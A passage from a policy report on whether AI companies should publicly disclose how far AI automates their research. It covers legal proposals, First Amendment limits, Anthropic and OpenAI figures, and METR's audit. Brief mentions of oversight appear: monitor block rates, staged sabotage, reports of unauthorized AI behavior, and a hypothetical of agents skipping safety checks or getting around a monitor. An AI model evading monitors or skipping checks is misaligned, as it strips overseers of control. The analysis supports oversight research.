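Under ARI's plan, officials would see each company's figures and the public would get an annual summary. Several researchers argue that the public has a right to know much more. However, almost none of them have proposed a law requiring companies to publish automation figures, and no major proposal would make publishing the full set of indicators a standalone requirement.

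### Who wants the public to see what

METR describes its mission as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and has published a proposal for improving outsiders' knowledge of the danger of losing control of frontier AI. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that the public has a right to understand what is happening inside AI companies. It proposed a norm, rather than a law, that companies disclose how they decide to scale up, which dangerous capabilities they find and how they reduce the risks of internal use, without having to disclose everything about their models. Two months later, METR gave the US government advice on what the government itself should find out, rather than on what companies should publish. It recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their R&D and preparing for the possibility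 of requiring reports on large training runs.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made an earlier case for public disclosure in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but they agreed that the public knew too little. They wanted companies to:

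- tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, as defined in their own safety plans
- publish the goals and principles they train models to follow
- publish their safety cases, which are arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details redacted
- protect whistleblowers

Ball and Kokotajlo said that each measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment. None of the measures would have produced regular figures on automation. A company would have had to announce a model's ability to automate AI research only if the company's own safety plan treated that ability as a major capability.

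The AI Futures Project now wants far more disclosure. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency," under which the public could see almost all frontier research, including code, experiments and training runs. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay secret. Companies would do their research in special datacenters that log what happens inside. Anyone could request information from the logs, but outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte per second to make it harder to steal a model's weights. Anyone could also rent computing power there and run experiments on models still in training. With this access, outsiders could calculate many of the indicators themselves. The plan would be binding as part of an agreement between the United States and China to regulate and slow AI development, so Congress could not enact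 it as an ordinary disclosure bill.

| Proposal | What the public would see | Legal duty or norm? | Automation figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2025 | Policies on scaling up, dangerous capabilities and risk reduction | Norm | No |
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | New capabilities, training goals, redacted safety cases | Either | No |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Nearly all frontier research | Binding, under a US–China deal | Yes, through the research logs |
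| IFP, 2026 | Safety frameworks and model specifications, plus automation data | Legal duty for the first two, norm for the data | Yes, voluntarily |
| ARI, 2026 | Industry aggregates and summaries on oversight | Legal duty | Mostly in aggregate |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Findings from tests of models | Legal duty | No |

The last row, from The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, shows that even a frontier developer accepts some compulsory publication. The dispute is mainly about whether it should cover how companies do their research as well as their models. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of IAPS, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that companies should disclose new capabilities soon after noticing them, so that people have longer to prepare.

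### Why the public might have a right to the figures

The public bears much of the risk. Testing a car or a toy before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the buyer. METR points out that an AI model can endanger people who never use it, even before its release, if someone steals it, an employee misuses it or it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Those people have not agreed to the risk and can't avoid it by choosing another product. This is a good reason to publish indicators of oversight, such as how much of the AI's work a person reviews and how often monitoring misses staged sabotage. It is a weaker reason to publish the capital share, which reveals little about danger.

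Publication would also let more people examine the evidence. A METR employee who ran the work on the *Frontier Risk Report* describes the limits of private disclosure in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to show in advance how each question to the companies related to the risk of misaligned AI. It could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could redact what they liked. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material. When other experts saw it, they raised many points that the group had missed.

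Officials would have a similar problem with confidential filings. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that if officials can't share what they know, the only well-informed experts they can consult work for the companies they regulate. Officials could ask rival developers to check one another, but all developers have an interest in resisting industry-wide rules.

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) note in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that outside researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images because they could look inside it. If a company instead published only that 27 percent of its experiment compute went to autonomous work, outsiders could compare the figure with earlier quarters and other companies, but they couldn't check it against usage logs. The prospect of outside scrutiny is therefore a much better argument for total research transparency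 than for a law that covers only the indicators.

Public disclosure also doesn't depend on a government's willingness to act. Suppose a company files a report showing that people now review only 5 percent of its AI's experiments. If the filing is confidential, an administration opposed to regulation could ignore it without anyone knowing. If the figure is public, legislators, investors, journalists and other governments can respond. Public reporting of factory pollution is based on the same idea. Public filings would also help courts decide whether a regulator had treated a company unfairly, because judges could compare that company with its competitors.

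Confidential reporting could worsen a problem that worries supporters of public disclosure. Ball and Kokotajlo warned that only AI companies and a few senior American officials might know about a very powerful system, and that such an imbalance is incompatible with republican government. The AI Futures Project adds that a company could secretly train its models to favor certain people or political views, and that government auditors who shared those views might allow it. Exposing such a hidden loyalty would require training records, but automation figures could show that one company's research had become far more automated than everyone else's. The public would want to know this before that company became too powerful to restrain.

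The AI Futures Project accepts that research methods would leak under its plan, that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and that the leading developers and much of the executive branch would probably oppose the plan.

### Tiered disclosure

The METR employee likes total research transparency but expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, because companies would otherwise have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Tiered disclosure is the usual compromise. The government or an auditor would see the company's own figures, incident reports and full risk assessments. Combining the existing proposals, the public version might contain:

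- each company's safety framework, which California already requires large developers to publish
- industry aggregates, such as the share of research compute going to autonomous work
- a summary of how people oversee AI research
- a prompt notice when a company reaches a major new capability, which Ball and Kokotajlo would let the government publish without naming the company
- redacted safety cases

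How useful published audits are depends on who controls the redactions. The AI Futures Project describes a fallback called filtered transparency, in which auditors work inside the research datacenters and publish reports on what they find. The public would learn almost as much as under total research transparency if the reports were lightly redacted, but almost nothing if they were heavily redacted. In METR's pilot, the companies decided what to remove, but METR stated that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where its report said so. A law could require every auditor to make a similar statement, so that readers would know whether the missing details mattered.

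Aggregate figures can also hide a large change at one company. Suppose staff at four developers review 50, 50, 50 and 20 percent of their AI's work, and the last figure then falls to 5 percent. The industry average drops only from about 43 to 39 percent, even though one company has nearly stopped checking. Publishing the lowest figure alongside the average would reveal the problem, but readers might guess which company it was.

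### The compelled-speech objection

In the United States, a law that forced companies to publish automation figures would probably face a lawsuit under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the three tests a court might apply. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say, and laws rarely pass it. Laws that regulate commercial speech face an intermediate test, which requires them to directly advance a substantial government interest and demand no more than that interest requires. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, is named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising. It applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most laws pass it.

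Companies have recently found it easier to argue for a stricter test. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required at crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is controversial. Courts have since rejected compulsory cancer warnings about the chemicals glyphosate and acrylamide, because scientists disagree about the danger. Experts also disagree about the danger of automating AI research. But a requirement to publish a figure is easier to defend than a requirement to print a warning, because a company can publish the figure without saying that automation is dangerous.

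The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in 2024. A state law required social media companies to report on how they moderated content, using categories the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation. A lower court had accepted the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It objected to making companies take positions on politically charged subjects, but suggested that California could still require them to disclose their existing moderation policies.

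The first major test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use or rely on a model (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). California calls them "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). But the judge applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, and cautioned that xAI might still win later. xAI appealed, and at the hearing on November 18 the Ninth Circuit panel seemed skeptical of its arguments (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). The court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI,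 *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

### Whether figures are safer than opinions

The best comparison for automation figures is a climate case that the Ninth Circuit decided nine days before the xAI hearing. California had ordered large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. By two votes to one, the court let the state require figures on companies' direct emissions and on emissions from the energy they buy, as The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains. The court found that the state probably could not require figures on suppliers' and customers' emissions, because these had too little to do with the company's own operations and transactions. It also found that requiring the risk reports probably violated the First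 Amendment, because companies would have to make predictions and subjective judgments.

By analogy, some automation disclosures look much safer than others:

| Possible public requirement | Closest precedent | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a company's research compute going to autonomous work | Company's own emissions: allowed | Fairly good |
| Share of AI-generated work that a person examined | Company's own emissions: allowed | Fairly good, if the law defines "examined" |
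| Existing rules on what AI agents may do | Existing moderation policies: probably allowed | Fairly good |
| How much AI research customers automate with the company's models | Suppliers' and customers' emissions: probably not allowed | Poor |
| Company's view of whether automation could lead to catastrophe | Climate-risk reports: probably not allowed | Poor |

A requirement to disclose numbers could still be struck down. In the climate case, the court accepted the emissions figures partly because they matter to investors. Investors in an AI company would probably also want to know how much of its research is automated. But the reasoning in the xAI case, which concerned people choosing between models, applies less well to a model that nobody outside the company can use. The dissenting judge in the climate case thought that usefulness to investors was not enough to make a figure commercial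 speech, and a higher court could agree.

The answers to some of ARI's proposed questions would be closer to opinions. A company can report as fact the percentage of work that people reviewed, but whether its review rules keep people in "real control" is a judgment, and the government would have chosen the terms. Using securities filings as a model, as ARI does, may not help much either. The lower court in the climate case refused to treat California's rules like securities regulation, because they covered private companies as well as those that sell shares to the public, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025).

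Confidential reporting reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it. Governments already require companies to file tax returns and many other records that the public never sees, and an automation figure sent to a regulator would be similar. However, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online companies to assess the risks their services posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court objected to making businesses give opinions on harmful content. The companies only had to give those assessments to the attorney general on request, and the law kept them confidential. A confidential report on whether automated research is dangerous could therefore face the same objection as a public one, while a confidential report of compute shares and review rates would be the easiest to defend. If the regulator combined those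 figures and published the totals itself, the public would learn something without companies having to publish anything.

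## What voluntary disclosure has revealed so far

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI does, although no law required them to. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published anything comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed a good deal about how heavily they use AI, but much less about how well people check its work.

### Anthropic's figures

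In June, Anthropic published internal data in the essay *When AI builds itself*. As of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders had also given a figure of 90 percent or more, but that included scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent figure counts only lines merged to production.

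The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

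The essay also includes rare evidence on research judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the model's suggestion was preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

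Anthropic acknowledged that human code review had become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, and Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company did not disclose what share of code a person still reads, a figure that would have been more useful for judging oversight.

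On September 17, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means AL4 on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no person is involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL4 can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, whereas at AL3 it can do large parts of a task under close human direction.

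More than 90 percent of Anthropic's R&D was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. If a training run is too slow, a researcher working at AL3 might ask Claude to test one possible cause, and the researcher would then read the result and choose the next test. At AL4, the researcher might ask Claude to find and fix the problem, then supervise while Claude chooses the tests. The company sorted the work using Slack messages and other internal records, so the percentages depend on how well those records show who did what.

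About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. This low rate could mean the agents behaved well or the monitor blocked too little.

Another automated system reviews the agents' activity afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of those. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts through this review. Researchers presumably read far more of the agents' output in their ordinary work, but Anthropic did not publish a figure for that.

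In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D, and about 12 percent of the compute used for research led by AI. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally, according to The Indian Express's *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Neither figure shows how much compute went to running AI researchers, and the company's filing to go public doesn't include that amount either.

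### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published its own account on September 6, announcing that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight-hour human workday, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents' total effort was less than that of the humans. The ratio doesn't measure results, so an agent's wasted day presumably counts as much as a productive one.

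The median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that researchers also had more compute by then, so AI may explain only part of the increase.

OpenAI was fairly open about what its agents could not do. The agents rarely did high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful runs over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, according to a Ukrainian article, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. The same article reports that monitoring can use about 20 percent as much compute as the AI activity it checks. That is a lot of compute, but the figure doesn't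 measure how much misbehavior the monitoring catches.

On September 16, OpenAI released its first six reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its AI and said it would publish such reports regularly. These are a step toward the metric on subversion incidents. But without a total count or an estimate of how many incidents go undetected, readers cannot tell whether such behavior is becoming more common.

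Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also called for a rule requiring AI companies to publicly disclose their progress toward recursive self-improvement. OpenAI goes further here than IFP, which would keep disclosure of automation figures voluntary.

### Comparing the companies

Google has released scattered figures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had helped cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The code figure covers all of Google, not just AI research, and both figures are now old.

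Google and Meta have told METR, an outside evaluator, more than they have told the public. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could read the raw written reasoning of both companies' internal models. xAI is not among the five companies that METR lists as past partners in such assessments.

The table compares the main disclosures. A dash means that the company does not appear to have published a comparable figure.

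| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in research | Claude led 26% (August) | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August) | — |
| AI-written code | Over 80% of merged code (May) | Faster coding, but no share given | Google only: over 25% of new code (2024) |
| Staff's estimate of uplift | About 4 times the output (March) | — | — |
| Scale of agent use | About 30,000 at once (August) | Over $600 a day for the median user (August) | — |
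| Monitoring of agents | One in 47,000 decisions blocked; about 50 transcripts a week sent to people | Can use about 20% as much compute as the activity it checks | — |
| Safety's share of research compute | About 6% (one week in July) | — | — |
| Reports on AI misbehavior | Planned through outside evaluators | Six released, more promised | — |

These figures don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI has automated more, because Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of the work, while OpenAI's 3.1 compares the effort of agents and people. A common measure may be possible soon, since both companies used Epoch AI's methods. Anthropic used them to grade how independently AI works, and OpenAI used them to sort agents' activity into six phases of research. Anthropic plans to update its measurements regularly and has suggested that other developers publish similar ones.

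Frontier developers do not appear to report regularly on several of the 14 metrics proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, including AI's part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, the defect rate in AI-generated work at different levels of human review, and the full list of actions their agents may take. None publishes its capital share as an indicator of automation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the two main figures in ARI's proposed filing, the share of compute used for autonomous work and the rate of human review.

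### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR carried out the most detailed outside check so far of a company's research automation. It worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

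METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change came from AI, and whether any bottleneck was likely to prevent further acceleration. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys broken down by team. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

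The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. METR also weighed the interviews and evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

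METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, this means Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI, and AI raised that to 2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest.

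In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the figure they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in one hour instead of 12 still has to wait for it to run, and the result may be useless.

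METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data. It also warned that it might have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favors tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It might also have underestimated the acceleration if growth had sped up again very recently.

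Outsiders could not have done this calculation from released models. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still have claimed that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. That may partly explain why Epoch AI's public benchmarking showed no speed-up as of August.

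### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

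Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

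This is a plausible reason to hide what is driving the speed-up. But it creates a problem for voluntary disclosure, because the evidence that best explains an acceleration is also likely to be the most useful to a competitor. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that progress had roughly doubled but removed much of the evidence that other experts would need to challenge it.

Anthropic had redacted nothing from a more limited METR review published two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined another part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR changed none of its conclusions. The review was based only on the internal version of the risk report, so it could have revealed much less secret material.

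### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

METR's access also made it possible to compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal views. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

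A reader would probably have taken the public statement to mean that a doubling was still some way off, though the statement was not clearly false, since 1.97 is less than 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The understatement was therefore about whether Anthropic had reached the point where its own safety framework called for more attention, and outsiders probably could not have noticed it without the private report.

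Anthropic's February risk report had a different weakness. METR (2026) found in May that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In both cases, the public learned more because an outsider could see non-public material, but METR needed Anthropic's agreement to get that access.

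On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models," not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not make those forecasts public.

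The filing is an imperfect example of voluntary disclosure, because a company selling shares to the public can face lawsuits and penalties if its registration documents mislead investors about something important. Anthropic might have published the statement anyway, since McCandlish had promised on November 5 to report within weeks on where the company stood against its framework. But the statement appeared in a document for which the company was legally liable, while the vaguer August wording appeared in a report it had designed itself.

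### Whether companies are becoming more open

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, has scored AI developers since 2023 on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, compute, model risks and how customers use the models. It shows whether developers keep up voluntary transparency over several years, though it does not measure research automation.

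| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Change in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but companies could submit reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | New indicators and a different set of companies |

The rise in 2024 came partly from companies disclosing new information when the researchers asked for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) interprets the sharp fall in 2025 as a decline in transparency. But some of the fall would have happened even if every company had disclosed as much as before, because the index changed that year. It added criteria on how companies acquire data, how people use models and how developers monitor that use. It also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14.

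The index is better evidence that openness varies between companies than that it is falling. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while the five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these large developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies could likewise publish only a few automation figures if that is enough to earn credit for openness.

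### The economics of selective disclosure

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that companies may reveal everything without a legal duty if disclosure is free and nobody can lie. Suppose product quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If every company stays silent, buyers assume a quality of 0.5, so any company above 0.5 gains by revealing its quality. Buyers then assume that the companies still silent average 0.25, so those above 0.25 reveal theirs too. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to disclose.

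Robert Verrecchia added a cost in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), such as the harm from giving information to competitors. Suppose that disclosure costs 0.2 and that companies above some cutoff *t* disclose. The silent companies lie between 0 and *t*, so buyers value them at *t*/2. A company exactly at the cutoff gets the same from speaking as from silence:

*t* − 0.2 = *t*/2, so *t* = 0.4

Companies with a quality above 0.4 disclose, and the rest stay silent. Disclosure costs 0.2, so a company with a quality of 0.7 gets 0.5 by disclosing, compared with 0.2 if it stays silent. A company with a quality of 0.3 would get only 0.1 by disclosing, so it stays silent. The public therefore sees only the good news, although buyers who understand this will think less of a silent company.

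Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence involves the kind of disclosure cost that Verrecchia described. But his model assumes that everyone agrees which news is good, and people disagree about whether a high level of automation is good news. A high figure for automation may attract investors, who expect faster progress and cheaper research, but alarm regulators, who worry about losing control.

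The example can include both audiences. Let automation run from 0 to 1, with investors rewarding a high figure and regulators penalizing it. With the same cost of 0.2, the outcome depends on how much the company cares about each audience:

| Weight the company gives to regulators, if investors count as 1 | Who discloses | Average automation among silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Companies above 0.4 | 0.2 |
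| 0.5 | Companies above 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Nobody | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Companies below 0.2 | 0.6 |

A company's silence suggests low automation if it cares mostly about investors, but high automation if it mainly fears regulation. Outsiders rarely know which concern is stronger, so they can learn little from the silence of Meta or xAI.

A company that discloses voluntarily may have mixed motives. Anthropic published its September figures while preparing to sell shares, and days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for government regulation and an industry slowdown. A rapid rise in AI-led research could impress investors and support his argument. President Trump had dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax," according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, so the company may not have expected a high figure to lead to tighter federal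 rules.

The original model fits oversight better, because investors and regulators should both prefer a company that checks more of its AI's work and catches more sabotage. A company with strong results would have reason to publish them unless doing so had serious drawbacks. Companies may not have published review rates because they have not measured them, because measuring them is expensive, or because the results are poor. Regulators have some reason to be suspicious, but they cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the records.

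## Whether a legal duty would make companies measure or say less

A reporting law could give regulators those records, but it could also leave them knowing less. If a careless statement can bring a penalty, a company's lawyers may limit what it shares. The company would also have a reason to measure less, because it would have to report what it found.

### How a duty could backfire

The chilling argument is that a reporting law could make companies tell the government less informally. Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer tells a CAISI official over the phone that the company's agents have started skipping a safety check and nobody knows why. This is a useful tip, but under a reporting law it might contradict the company's last filing or suggest that the company should have filed a report. The company's lawyers would want to approve such calls in advance, and the official might get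 a vaguer account weeks later.

The willful-ignorance argument concerns whether a company would measure in the first place. Suppose it would cost a company $1 million to measure how much of its AI's work people review, and the result would be worth $3 million to its managers. The result has an even chance of being embarrassing. Publishing an embarrassing result would cost the company $10 million in lost business, while explaining it privately to a regulator would cost $2 million.

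| Rule (invented figures) | Value of measuring | Value of not measuring | Does the company measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 3 − 1 = $2 million | 0 | Yes |
| Publish whatever it knows | 3 − 1 − 5 = −$3 million | 0 | No |
| Tell a regulator whatever it knows | 3 − 1 − 1 = $1 million | 0 | Yes |
| Measure and publish, with an expected fine of $4 million for not measuring | −$3 million | −$4 million | Yes |

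In the second row, the law does harm because managers lose information that would have helped them oversee the research. California's SB 53 has some of this weakness, because a company that does fewer assessments of internal use has less to summarize for the state. But the company can't avoid the subject altogether, because its published framework has to cover internal use.

### The evidence from AI companies

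The direct evidence that a legal duty would make companies measure or say less is mostly testimony from participants in the CSET workshop, along with the Frontier Model Forum's warning. Toner and colleagues give no example of a company that shared less after a law passed, but they could hardly have done so, because the workshop took place before California's law existed.

Events since then slightly favor the opposite view. Company lawyers and communications staff already reviewed what METR received under a purely voluntary arrangement, so lawyers get involved even without a legal duty. Anthropic described its acceleration more plainly in its securities filing, despite the legal liability, than in its own risk report. Anthropic and OpenAI also published far more about automation in 2026, after SB 53 took effect, than before. None of this isolates the effect of a legal duty, because SB 53 doesn't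 require automation figures, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and there is no record of phone calls that companies chose not to make.

The Hugging Face breach is also ambiguous evidence about whether companies are candid without a legal duty. OpenAI disclosed it even though, as IFP points out, neither California's law nor New York's would have required disclosure. But the victim was another company, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the breach secret for long.

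There is even less evidence on willful ignorance. No law requires figures on human review, so a reporting duty cannot explain why companies publish none.

Other industries have much longer experience with reporting. Three US systems make useful comparisons because their designs differ so much:

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Toxics Release Inventory | SEC cyber incident rule |
|---|---|---|---|
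| **Legal force** | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory for material incidents |
| **Who reports** | Individuals, such as pilots | Factories | Listed companies |
| **Who sees the report** | NASA, then the public without names | Government and the public | The public |
| **Trigger** | Anything the reporter considers unsafe | A fixed quantity of a chemical in a year | The company's judgment that an incident is material |
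| **Form** | A written account | Quantities in common units | A written account |

### Aviation: candor without counts

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program in 1975 and had NASA run it from the next year, since pilots might not admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

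NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report for details before they remove the name and add the account to a public database. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will still waive the penalty for someone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years, among other conditions. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed one.

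This is good evidence that people will describe their own errors when they are protected, but weak evidence of how common the errors are. NASA warns users of the database that the reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports may only mean that more pilots have heard of the program. A similar system for AI might reveal that agents had found a way around a monitor, but it could not show that human review had fallen from 20 percent of the agents' work to 5 percent.

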